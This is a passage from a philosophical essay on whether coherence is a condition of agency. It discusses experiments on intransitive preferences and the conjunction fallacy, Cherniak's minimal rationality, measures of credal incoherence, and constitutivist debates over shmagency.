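The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that any such result could show people to be irrational. His paper *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* appeared in *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1981, with commentaries by Kahneman, Tversky and many others (reprinted as Cohen 2012). Cohen argues that standards of good reasoning rest only on what ordinary people find right on reflection. The same intuitions are our evidence of how well people can reason, so their ability cannot fall short of the standard. When they go wrong, something has interfered with that ability, as when a fluent speaker garbles a sentence. In his view, an experimenter who claims to have shown irrationality has observed a slip, found a gap in someone's education, or applied the wrong standard.

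Much of the evidence from the Linda studies fits Cohen's view. Subjects generally accepted the conjunction rule when it was stated abstractly, and a group of doctors who were shown their errors were dismayed and did not defend them. But when Tversky and Kahneman presented the correct argument about Linda beside the argument from resemblance, 65 per cent of 58 students found the resemblance argument more convincing. The gambles are harder for Cohen to accommodate. Subjects' intuitions favoured both transitivity and a rule that violates it, so he would need a further reason to say which is the standard.

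Even if Cohen is right, his argument gives little support to the constitutive thesis. He defends people's ability to reason, whereas the strict version of the thesis requires their actual attitudes to be coherent. A student who is able to reason about probability may have incoherent credences about Linda until she notices, just as a fluent speaker who garbles a sentence has still said something ungrammatical.

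Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, quotes Dennett's argument about people who sincerely say contradictory things. We can insist that such a person doesn't mean what he says, or take his word for it and credit him with irrational beliefs. Dennett thought neither option was stable, because the intentional stance assumes rationality, and so "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". If he is right, nobody can infer irrationally, because to infer is to form new beliefs from old ones, and a creature that did so irrationally would have no beliefs.

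Stich replied that we routinely describe irrational believers without trouble. He took his example from the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, who showed people four half-covered cards. The subjects had to say which cards they needed to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had a circle on the right. Only five of 128 university students answered correctly. Some of the others were then shown the hidden halves, agreed that the fourth card made the rule false, and still insisted that they had needed to see only the first. They understood the task and plainly believed what they said.

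Stich explained this by saying that when we attribute beliefs to someone, we assume she is like us in the relevant ways. We can therefore understand her mistake if we can imagine making it ourselves. He agreed with Dennett that if someone seems to believe a blatant contradiction, we suspect we have misunderstood her, but he thought this was only because we cannot imagine believing it too.

Stich has the stronger argument about the gambles. The fourth subject wanted large prizes and good odds, and believed that neighbouring gambles had much the same odds. These attitudes explain his choices even though the choices form a cycle. The explanation even does well by Dennett's own standard of predictive success, since Tversky used it to predict where the cycles would occur. The cycles also all ran in the same direction, which noise would not have produced. This matters because Veit mentions a more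 recent version of the intentional stance, developed for economics, that could explain away some intransitive preferences as noise.

The Linda case is less clear-cut. We can easily make sense of a student who thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but that doesn't show that the students in the experiment thought so. One subject conceded the conjunction rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Perhaps she had been reporting how closely Linda resembled each description, in which case an interpreter would be right not to attribute incoherent credences to her. That explanation is less plausible for the students who bet on the longer sequence of colours with a real prize at stake.

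Dennett also suggested that we can expect evolved creatures to be rational. As Stich reconstructs the argument, natural selection favours ways of reasoning that yield mostly true beliefs, and these are the rational ones. Stich answered with John Garcia's experiments on rats. Rats that ate food with a distinctive flavour and then fell ill from radiation avoided that flavour, as though they believed the food had poisoned them. In the wild, too, most of rats' illnesses probably have nothing to do with what they ate. But a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food and may die if it eats a poisonous one again, so the habit can be worth having even if it is usually mistaken. Tversky defended his subjects' rule in much the same way.

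None of this refutes the approximate version of the constitutive thesis. If people are largely coherent, a creature whose attitudes were mostly incoherent would be very unlike us, and on Stich's account we could not describe its beliefs either. But his account has the awkward consequence that whether we can credit a creature with beliefs would depend on how far we can imagine reasoning as it does. We might fail with a creature whose reasoning was orderly but strange.

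### Three advisers

The gambles count against Dennett only if Tversky's subjects really had circular preferences. But people vary in their choices between the same two options, as Davidson and Marschak had noted, so an experimenter has to decide how to infer their preferences from how often they choose each option. Two common conditions on these frequencies are weak and strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. *Weak* stochastic transitivity, which Tversky tested, requires her to choose A over C at least half the time. *Strong* stochastic transitivity requires her to choose A over C at least as often as she makes the more frequent of the other two choices.

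In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that someone can violate the weak condition without ever having circular preferences. In their example, a doctoral student called Jim repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching that day. On Mondays this ranks the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. She has a consistent ranking every day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines the days. Condorcet showed in 1785 that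 a majority's preferences among three candidates can be circular in the same way, even when each voter ranks the candidates consistently.

Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses A over B nine times in ten, B over C nine times in ten and A over C seven times in ten. This adviser's choices look more consistent, but no changing series of rankings could produce them. He ranks B above A on at most a tenth of occasions, and C above B on at most another tenth. On all the others he ranks A above B and B above C, so he ought to choose A over C at least eight times in ten. In general, if someone has a transitive ranking on every occasion, the frequencies must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

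P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The third row of this table is an invented adviser who passes every test.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Left side of the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | violated | violated | 1 (allowed) |
| Bob's adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | satisfied | violated | 1.1 (too high) |
| A third adviser | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | satisfied | satisfied | 0.5 (allowed) |

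### Reanalysis and new data

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to the 1969 choices. Subject 1 chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and a over e 15 per cent, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. This subject's choices broke six of the 20 inequalities that hold for five options. Each percentage comes from only 20 choices, so luck could easily account for excesses of this size. Six of the eight subjects broke at least one inequality, but only Subject 3 did so to a statistically significant degree. That result may well be chance, because the eight came from a pool of 18, and 18 tests at the usual 5 per cent level can be expected to give up to 0.9 false positives.

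The original statistics were also flawed. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had pointed out in 1985 that the standard significance test does not apply to conditions like weak stochastic transitivity, which only require a frequency to be on one side of a limit. With the correct test, only one of the violations Tversky reported was significant. Hardly anyone noticed, and Regenwetter and colleagues counted at least 110 later studies that still cited the 1969 paper as having shown that people violate transitivity or rational choice. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 did favour Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues objected that it did not allow for changing rankings.

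They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. The first set of gambles used the original prizes, converted to 2007 dollars, which ranged from $22.40 to $28. The gambles in the second set all had the same average winnings, to make the choices harder, and the third set offered prizes such as 40 film rentals. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. In the first set, four students violated at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly. The same student was the only one to commit a significant violation in the second set, and nobody did in the third. To check that their test could detect violations, they simulated 1,000 people whose choice frequencies did not fit any mixture of rankings, and the test detected 77 per cent of them.

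This is good evidence that circular preferences are rarer, or at least harder to demonstrate, than psychologists had supposed, but weaker evidence that Tversky's subjects had none. Suppose a woman prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e and e to a, all at once, but mistakenly chooses the other option one time in five. On those five pairs, her choices will have the same frequencies as those of someone who switches at random among five proper rankings (abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd). Subject 1 departed from the circle in 18 per cent of choices on those pairs, which is close to one in five. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledged that a model with intransitive preferences might fit the same data, but preferred their own because it is simpler and makes no allowance for mistaken choices.

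The fourth subject's choice frequencies pass the 2011 test comfortably, but he explained his choices by a rule that produces cyclic preferences. Jim's adviser can say what changed from Monday to Wednesday, but nobody has found anything that would have changed the students' rankings of five gambles from one minute to the next. If their rankings did keep changing, the students had transitive preferences at each moment but hardly any settled preferences among the gambles. Davidson and his co-authors had suggested in 1955 that preferences are dispositions that last for some time. On that view, these students would have violated completeness instead of transitivity. Some may have been indifferent, but the experiments forced them to choose. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that future experiments let people say they have no preference.

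Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of the kind of rule Tversky described and found few people whose choices fitted one, so most people do not choose between gambles this way. But psychologists have not agreed that the cycles are an illusion. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman 2024) compares explanations of the violations in which people trade one feature off against another with explanations in which they don't, such as Tversky's rule.

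The conjunction fallacy does not face the same objection. If the students had answered the question about Linda at random, about half would have chosen "feminist bank teller", not 85 per cent. Changes of mind can't explain the result either, because a single answer breaks the rule, whereas a cycle takes at least three choices. Anyone who denies that the students had incoherent credences has to argue that they meant something else by their answers, but the students who bet on the colours of the die gave no verbal answer to reinterpret. A defender of the approximate version can accept that the students were incoherent, since people who misjudge Linda or a die may be coherent about most other things.

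## How much coherence an agent needs, from 1981

If the students who misjudged Linda still had beliefs because they were coherent about most other things, it matters how much less coherent they could have been and still had beliefs. Davidson set no limit, and Lewis required only that people be near enough to rational. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) looked for an answer in why we attribute beliefs and desires to people, which is largely to predict what they will do.

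He begins with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". She runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that she wanted the photograph, believed that fire would destroy it, and would act on that desire and belief together. The trick would fail with someone who never combined her beliefs and desires, but it doesn't require a perfect reasoner.

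### Between no inferences and all of them

Suppose that having a belief required no rationality, and that people believed whatever they would say yes to. Holmes's opponent might then agree that the room was on fire, that fire destroys photographs and that she wanted to keep hers, yet water the plants instead of rescuing it. If she could also hold any number of contradictory beliefs, she might believe that there was no fire and act on that. Holmes could not use her beliefs to predict what she would do. Cherniak concludes that a creature with no coherence has no beliefs, but his argument shows only that attributing beliefs to it would be pointless. To show that it has none, he needs something like Davidson's argument about content.

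At the other extreme, an agent would do everything that, according to her beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires, so she would have to draw every inference that might help her. Many mathematicians have wanted all their lives to know whether the axioms of arithmetic imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They haven't found out, but nobody doubts that they accept the axioms. Perfect consistency is also out of reach, because a contradiction among someone's beliefs can be as hard to find as a proof.

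In a 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak calculated how hard it can be to check beliefs for consistency with a truth table. The table lists every combination of truth and falsity, so *n* independent propositions need 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows. He imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for twenty billion years, then the estimated age of the universe. It could not finish the table for a set of beliefs with only 138 independent propositions. His arithmetic is correct. Light crosses a proton in about 6 × 10<sup>−24</sup> seconds, and twenty billion years is about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, so the computer would check about 10<sup>41</sup> of the 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows. Doubling its running time would let it handle only one more proposition.

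Other methods are much faster than truth tables for many sets of beliefs, though no known method is fast for all of them. A person can also have consistent beliefs without checking them, especially if she is very cautious about what she believes. The calculation rules out a general ability to find and remove every inconsistency. Cherniak adds that it would be irrational for a finite creature even to try, because it would have more urgent things to do.

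So Cherniak requires something in between. An agent must attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that seem appropriate given her beliefs and desires. To do that, she must make some of the sound inferences that seem useful to her and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise. Suppose we say that a man who lives below a dam and doesn't want to drown believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If he never drew obvious and useful conclusions, such as that the dam will break, Cherniak would deny that he had those beliefs. Making useless inferences, such as "p and p" from "p", would not change this. Cherniak also requires that an agent not do too many things that make no sense given her beliefs and desires, because a creature that moved at random would eventually do something that fit any beliefs we attributed to it.

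Cherniak does not require an agent's preferences to be transitive. He complains that Davidson moves from saying that agents need "a large degree" of consistency to treating a cycle of preferences as unintelligible. Cherniak thinks a strict transitivity condition is false of people, because inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of what they say and do. The subject who told Tversky the rule he used to choose gambles is a good example.

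### Which inferences are "some"?

Dennett had asked what could guide us in choosing a standard of rationality below perfection. Cherniak answers that the psychology of the particular creature can guide us. People find some inferences much easier than others. Almost anyone who believes that the dam will break if it rains can see that if the dam doesn't break, it hasn't rained. It takes more work to get from "There is someone such that, if he leaves, everyone will be late" to "If everyone leaves, everyone will be late", though that inference is just as valid. We expect people to make the easy inferences and forgive them for missing the hard ones.

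Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, sets a stricter standard of coherence for beliefs that someone is currently thinking about than for those stored in memory. He describes a man called Smith who looks into a petrol tank to see whether it is empty, using a lit match for light. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he does not want to die. Cherniak's explanation is that people can think about only a few things at once and store the rest in something like a filing system. Smith needed light, so he consulted what he knew about means of illumination, but the fact about petrol was filed under means of ignition. His mistake would be stranger if he had both beliefs in mind and still failed to connect them.

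He likewise explains circular preferences as the result of never considering all three together. This explanation would fit Worsnip's philosopher, who compares his Saturday plans two at a time, but not Davidson's tenant, who states his whole cycle in one conversation.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a decision theory on a similar idea. They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different condition of choice, and assume only local coherence. Smith could then use one set of credences when he lights bonfires and another when he looks for things in the dark. Expected utility theory still applies to each choice, even though his mind as a whole is incoherent. But this makes "some" more precise only if there is a limit on how finely we may divide a mind. If we could add a new fragment for every occasion, we could describe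 anyone as locally coherent, and the theory would predict nothing.

These theories help us work out which inferences a person will probably make, but not how many she can miss before she stops having beliefs. Cherniak accepts this and treats belief as a cluster concept, so that nearly any of the expected inferences may be absent, but not all of them. He argues that a vague standard can still be useful, just as we can warn someone that an antique chair is fragile without knowing what weight would break it.

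The more awkward consequence is that the standard varies with the creature. A creature that found every inference too hard would meet the standard without making any. Cherniak rules this out by requiring an agent to make some inferences, but in 1981 he left open whether there is any inference that every agent must be able to make, such as inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". In a companion paper he held that an agent could lack any particular one. *The Universality of Logic* argues against him that every rational creature has certain logical abilities, so no correct account of a creature's psychology could count them as too hard for it. The standard would then include a minimum that is the same for every rational creature, though probably a modest one, since the students who misjudged Linda had plenty of logical ability and still gave incoherent answers.

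### The price of 0.6 and 0.6

Credences seem to offer more precision, because they are numbers and we can measure how far apart they are. But perfect rationality may not be an ideal that people can be near to or far from. Cherniak thought that it often relates to real people as phlogiston theory relates to real gases, and not as the ideal gas laws do. In *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, Hooker (1994) examines his arguments by distinguishing idealisations that merely simplify quantities, and so can be reversed, from degenerate ones, which cannot. Measuring a person's distance from coherence makes most sense if coherence is an idealisation of the first kind.

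The philosopher Lyle Zynda suggested in 1996 that coherence can be an ideal for people who will never reach it, provided that we can compare how close they come. He compared them by which parts of their credences are coherent when taken alone. The woman with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has two credences that are each coherent alone but incoherent together. The same is true of someone who is certain of both, so Zynda's comparison ranks the two people equally, although the second person's credences make much less sense. Staffel objected that a measure of incoherence should take the size of the credences into account.

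Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, used Dutch books to measure incoherence. If the two tickets in Ramsey's argument pay 1 each and cost the woman 0.6 each, her sure loss is 0.2. If the tickets paid 100 and cost 60, she would lose 20, but her credences would be no worse. Schervish and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the amount that one party has at risk. She could lose 0.6 on each ticket, so her rate is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17. The seller could lose only 0.4 on each, which gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. *Measures of incoherence* (2002), by the same three authors, adds a neutral rate, which divides the loss by the tickets' total face value and gives 0.2 / 2 = 0.10.

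The measure of incoherence was meant for practical use. Scientists commonly test every hypothesis at the same level, such as 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of the data. This practice is inconsistent with maximising expected utility, and *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing* (2002) uses the rate of loss to distinguish slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones. A high rate gives scientists a reason to change their procedure, but it doesn't suggest that they lack beliefs.

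We can also measure the woman's incoherence without bets, as the distance from her credences to the nearest coherent pair. Her credences are 0.6 and 0.6, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Each credence would change by 0.1, so the straight-line distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

### Anna, Ben and three horses

These measures all give a coherent person a score of zero, but they don't always rank incoherent people in the same order. Suppose that exactly one of three horses, Red, Blue and Green, will win a race. Anna has credence 0.6 in Red, 0.6 in Blue and 0 in Green. Ben has credence 0.4 in Red, 0.4 in Blue and 0.44 in Green. Anna's credences add up to 1.2 and Ben's to 1.24. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for Anna, and 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36 for Ben.

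| Measure | Anna | Ben | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss on one ticket per horse, each paying 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Ben |
| Straight-line distance to the nearest coherent credences | 0.141 | 0.139 | Anna |
| Sure loss divided by what the buyer has at risk | 0.17 | 0.19 | Ben |
| Sure loss divided by what the seller has at risk | 0.25 | 0.14 | Anna |

(In the last row, the seller doesn't bother to offer Anna a ticket on Green, which she thinks worthless.)

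Anna has to change two credences by 0.1 each, while Ben has to change three by 0.08 each. Straight-line distance squares the changes before adding them, so it gives more weight to a few large changes than to several small ones. Adding up the changes without squaring them gives 0.20 for Anna and 0.24 for Ben, which equal their losses on the tickets.

*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) reviews several distance measures that track Dutch book losses. The sum of the changes equals the largest sure loss when no ticket may pay more than 1. Straight-line distance equals the largest sure loss when the *squares* of the payouts may add up to no more than 1. Under this second limit, Anna's worst deal is two tickets that pay about 0.71 each, on which she loses 0.141, and Ben's is three that pay about 0.58 each, on which he loses 0.139. Choosing a distance therefore amounts to choosing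 a limit on the bets, and nothing about Anna's or Ben's mind determines which limit to use.

### Why coming closer is better

An ideal that nobody can reach is of little use unless it is better to be nearer to it. Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that being closer to coherence is better. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, anyone with incoherent credences can nudge them towards coherence in some way that is guaranteed both to make them more accurate and to reduce that person's exposure to Dutch books.

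The rain example shows how. Let inaccuracy be the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't). The woman's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain then have an inaccuracy of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. If she lowers both to 0.55, her inaccuracy falls to 0.505 in either case, and her sure loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

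But it matters how she moves closer to coherence. If she moved to 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, her sure loss would also fall to 0.10. Her score would be a very good 0.05 if it rained, but a very bad 1.45 if it didn't. So we can't infer that one person's credences are better than another's just because they are closer to coherence. Konek broadly accepts Staffel's strategy but thinks it needs a small change.

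It is harder to say how an incoherent agent should learn. A coherent agent normally updates by conditionalisation: she divides her credence in each claim conjoined with what she has learned by her credence in what she has learned. De Bona and Staffel point out that this rule isn't defined for people who start out incoherent. They extend one of the main arguments for it to say what a good updating plan should achieve for such people. Babic objects that comparisons of rationality among incoherent agents are too sensitive to luck.

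Whether an incoherent agent becomes coherent after learning something can depend on luck. Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather. She gives 0.25 to rain with a picnic and 0.25 to rain without one, which add up to 0.5 as they should. But she gives 0.5 to dry weather with a picnic and 0.1 to dry weather without one, which add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. If she learns that it is raining and divides by 0.5, her credences in a picnic and no picnic are both 0.5, which is coherent. If she learns that it is dry and does the same, they are 1 and 0.2, which is incoherent because they add up to more than 1.

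Even if these difficulties have solutions, the argument supports coherence as an ideal, not as a condition of agency. It gives someone with incoherent credences a reason to change them. She could hardly have that reason if her incoherence meant she had no credences.

### A dinner party for a finite host

Cherniak's agents are too limited to draw every inference. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) considers how similar limits affect choice. He adds to expected utility theory the assumption that choices are *tractable*, which rules out only behaviour that would require solving problems thought to be fundamentally hard. With every known method, the time needed to solve such problems can grow explosively as they get bigger.

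Camara proves that choices that are tractable and satisfy the expected utility axioms are indistinguishable from forms of *choice bracketing*, in which a person splits a large decision into smaller ones and makes each separately. This works well if the parts don't affect one another. Someone who values each item in a shop independently can decide on forty items one at a time. But if the value of one item depends on which others she buys, there may be no such shortcut, and forty items make more than a trillion possible baskets. Maximising expected utility is therefore intractable unless the utility function has a structure that lets the decision be divided.

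Camara proves that a decision-maker with limited computing power can be objectively better off using heuristics that an outside observer would consider irrational. For example, a host may want to invite as many of her acquaintances as possible, but no two who will quarrel. Nobody knows a method that finds the best guest list for every pattern of feuds and stays manageable as the number of acquaintances grows. If she decides about each person separately, she ignores the feuds and may invite people who will quarrel. She does better with a rough rule, in which she invites the person with the fewest enemies, crosses those enemies off the list, and repeats. But her lists for different sets of acquaintances may not maximise any single utility function.

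This is a problem for the view that agents should get as close to the axioms as they can. The host who ignores the feuds may satisfy the axioms perfectly and get a worse party than the host with the rough rule. It would be odd to regard her as more of an agent when the other host is pursuing the same aim more successfully.

A defender of the approximate version can reasonably reply that the second host's desires are coherent. She wants a large, peaceful party, and only her choices violate the axioms. An interpreter could attribute that desire to her and explain the choices by her lack of time. But only those who think desires are more than patterns of choice can give this reply. Camara's result is also not an excuse for every cycle, because it concerns decisions with many interacting parts, and Mr. S. had only three posts to compare.

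### Looking for the line

All these measures change smoothly as credences change, and nothing in the mathematics marks one value as the end of agency. Who counts as an agent would also depend on which measure we used. If we put the limit at a straight-line distance of 0.14, Ben is an agent and Anna isn't. If we put it at a loss of 0.22 on the tickets, Anna is an agent and Ben isn't. Even if we chose a much higher limit to be safe, the measures would still disagree about some of the people near it.

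We must also decide which credences to include. The worst possible pair is certainty in both rain and no rain, at a distance of about 0.71. Someone who seemed to have that pair might be confused, joking or fragmented, and we would look at the rest of what she thought before deciding that she had no beliefs. But if we add up incoherence over all her credences, people with more opinions will tend to score worse, and a well-read person could count as less of an agent than someone with few opinions. If we take an average instead, someone could improve her score by acquiring thousands of trivial opinions about numbers.

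Calculating the score would also be hard. Full beliefs are credences of 1, and those credences are coherent only if the beliefs are consistent. So anyone who could always tell whether credences were coherent could also tell whether beliefs were consistent, which is the problem Cherniak's computer could not solve.

A deeper difficulty is that the measures apply only to someone who already has credences. To say that Anna is 0.141 away from coherence, we must first know that her credence in Red is 0.6. If incoherence could leave a creature with no credences, the measures would have nothing to apply to. An interpreter could treat the numbers as provisional and reject any interpretation that made its subject too incoherent. She would then be using the measure to choose between interpretations of one creature, as Lewis's "near enough" requires, and would have to weigh each interpretation's score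 against how well it fitted the creature's evidence and behaviour. She could conclude little from a perfect score, because credences that obey the probability laws but never influence what a creature does fail Cherniak's condition completely.

That condition concerns the link between attitudes and action, and it suggests a different place to look for the limit. On Cherniak's view, attributing beliefs and desires to a creature is pointless once it no longer helps us predict what the creature will do. How much it helps is a matter of degree and depends partly on what else we know about the creature's psychology, but it has little to do with the size of a Dutch book. Mr. S.'s choices remain predictable even if he loses $25 at every step until his money runs out, so the department head still knows which post to offer him next.

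## Whether a condition of agency can be a norm, from 1997

Anyone who watched Mr. S. hand over his third $25 would probably tell him to sort out his preferences. But if the constitutive thesis is true, it is hard to see what sort of advice this is. If nobody can be an agent and have circular preferences, then either Mr. S. doesn't have them or he isn't an agent and can't take advice. If he can have them and still be an agent, then transitivity is not a condition of agency, and we can't tell him to comply on the grounds that he is an agent. The same dilemma arises for every coherence requirement, since a requirement can guide agents only if they can break it, and in that case their agency does not depend on meeting it.

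Davidson's view that irrationality needs a rational background allows for lapses, so it seems to avoid the dilemma. But it only requires Mr. S. to be coherent about most things, and he already is. It doesn't follow that he has any reason to be coherent about the three posts. Constitutivists want a closer connection between norms and agency. They hold that norms bind us because complying with them is part of what it is to be an agent. Their debate has mostly been about taking the means to one's ends, which is a simpler case than transitivity.

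### What means-end coherence requires

In Worsnip's example, you know that your friend's partner is cheating on her, and you intend to be the one who tells her. Today is your last chance, and you know the only way to do it is to phone her. But you don't intend to phone her.

Something has gone wrong, but the rule you have broken is surprisingly hard to state. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?* (2009), tries several versions. It can't be that people ought to take the means to whatever they desire. Someone may long for world peace while believing that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. She shouldn't do that, and she needn't stop valuing peace either. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, also denies that there is any requirement to take the means to ends one merely happens to desire. So the rule must be about ends that a person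 *intends*. It must also let her change her mind. If a man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring and finds that he would have to steal one, he should drop the plan. Finlay ends up with roughly this:

*If you intend an end and believe that some act is necessary for it, you ought either to intend the act or to stop intending the end.*

This is much weaker than a requirement to maximise expected utility, because even someone who chooses a slow and expensive way of reaching her end satisfies it.

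Finlay sets two tests for a norm of reason. It must be possible to break the norm, and it must be so clearly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He argues that every version of the means-end rule fails one test or the other.

### Korsgaard's roller coaster

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, asks why anyone ought to take the means to their ends. She argues that neither traditional answer works. Rationalists can't explain how this principle could motivate anyone, and empiricists in the tradition of Hume can't explain how it could guide anyone. She argues instead that its authority comes from the agent's autonomy. When you will an end, you give yourself a law, and taking the means is part of what you have committed yourself to.

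In one of Korsgaard's examples, a woman has resolved to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. Korsgaard thinks the woman still wills the end and is failing to take the means. Finlay quotes a further argument from a book Korsgaard published in 1996. If I always let myself be "derailed by difficulty or dread or dullness", she says, I never really will an end. My will is then no different from whichever desire is strongest at the moment, so I don't exist as an agent.

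The argument depends on the word "always". The woman at the roller coaster probably does many other things she sets out to do, and she will still be an agent if she doesn't get on. At most, Korsgaard has shown that agents must *usually* take the means to their ends, which does not explain why this woman ought to get on this ride.

Korsgaard also argues that the means-end principle can't require us to take the means to our ends unless there are some ends that we ought to have. Finlay agrees, but he doesn't believe that reason requires us to have any particular ends. He therefore concludes that it doesn't require us to take the means to the ends we have either.

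### Ann and the Tortoise

James Dreier defended a minimal form of practical rationality in the same 1997 collection, without relying on Korsgaard's account of the will. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes his rule that if you desire something and believe a certain act will achieve it, you ought to do the act. A follower of Hume might say that this rule, like any other, applies only to people who desire to follow it. Dreier replies with the example of Ann, who is not moved by the rule.

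Suppose that Ann wants to catch a train and believes that she will catch it if she leaves now, but this desire and belief don't move her to leave. Giving her a second desire, to do whatever will achieve what she desires, wouldn't help. Leaving now would satisfy that desire too, but Ann's problem is that believing an act will satisfy a desire doesn't move her to do it. A third desire, to act on the second, would fail for the same reason.

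Dreier called this the Tortoise argument, after a story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion, but the Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. However many premises he accepts, he won't reach the conclusion unless he infers it from them.

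The argument is good, but it supports something weaker than a norm. As Jollimore points out, Ann doesn't have to acknowledge the rule, only to be motivated as it requires. A disposition to do what she thinks will get her what she wants would stop the regress, and she could have that disposition without thinking that she ought to do anything. The argument also doesn't extend to transitivity. Mr. S. has no trouble with means and ends. He pays whenever he sees that $25 will get him a post he prefers, and nobody could pump money out of him if he didn't.

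### "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent"

Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody can be an agent without following certain norms. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why that should matter to anyone. The rules of chess are constitutive of chess, but they give you no reason to move your bishop diagonally unless you have a reason to play chess. You could instead play shmess, which has slightly different rules. Enoch imagines someone who is happy to be a *shmagent*, someone much like an agent but without whatever aim or norm is supposed to be constitutive of agency. The norms bind this person only if he has a reason to be an agent, and that reason can't come from the norms themselves.

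Enoch objects to the claim that norms get their authority from being conditions of agency. He could accept the constitutive thesis, that nothing counts as an agent unless it is coherent, and still deny that this gives anyone a reason to be coherent.

The standard reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two reasons. Anyone who plays chess, or any other game, is exercising agency, and so is anyone who decides to stop. And while you can consider whether chess is worth playing without playing it, you can't consider whether agency is worth having without exercising it, because weighing reasons is something that agents do. The shmagent who demands a reason is therefore already exercising the agency he claims not to care about. Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents, by falling asleep or dying, and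 can even do so deliberately, but someone who decides to take a sleeping pill is still exercising agency in making that decision.

In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) applies a newer version of the objection to coherence requirements. Even if no agent can reason her way out of agency, there might be creatures that were never agents. One might have states very like intentions but no tendency to intend the means to what it "intends". Leffler thinks such a creature could reasonably ask whether it should be an agent. Ferrero could answer that anything able to ask for a reason and weigh the answer is an agent in his broad sense.

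If so, we need to know how much coherence it takes to ask for a reason. It must take some, because a creature that connected none of its thoughts couldn't follow the answer. But Davidson's tenant kept his circular preferences among three houses while arguing about whether they were irrational. So the appeal to inescapability would protect only a modest kind of coherence, which wouldn't include transitivity, let alone the independence axiom. Ferrero doesn't claim otherwise, since he leaves aside the question of which norms we can derive from agency.

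Some philosophers think constitutivists need not show that agency is inescapable. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. Enoch's later paper, *Shmagency Revisited*, maintains that constitutive norms may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. Swanepoel (2019), in *What it Takes to Successfully Ground Rationality Norms in a Constitutive Account*, agrees with Enoch that existing accounts can't explain why we should care about being agents. She proposes that we choose to be agents, and keep choosing it, and that we accept the norms of rationality along with agency, though on the face of it only an agent could make that choice.

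### A bad house is still a house

Korsgaard answers the violation dilemma by comparing agents with houses. In *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, Pauer-Studer explains that a house, on this comparison, needs walls and a roof arranged to provide shelter. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. The leak is a fault because houses are for shelter, whether or not the owner minds getting wet. Something with no walls and no roof isn't a house at all. A standard can therefore be part of what makes something a house even though many houses fall short of it.

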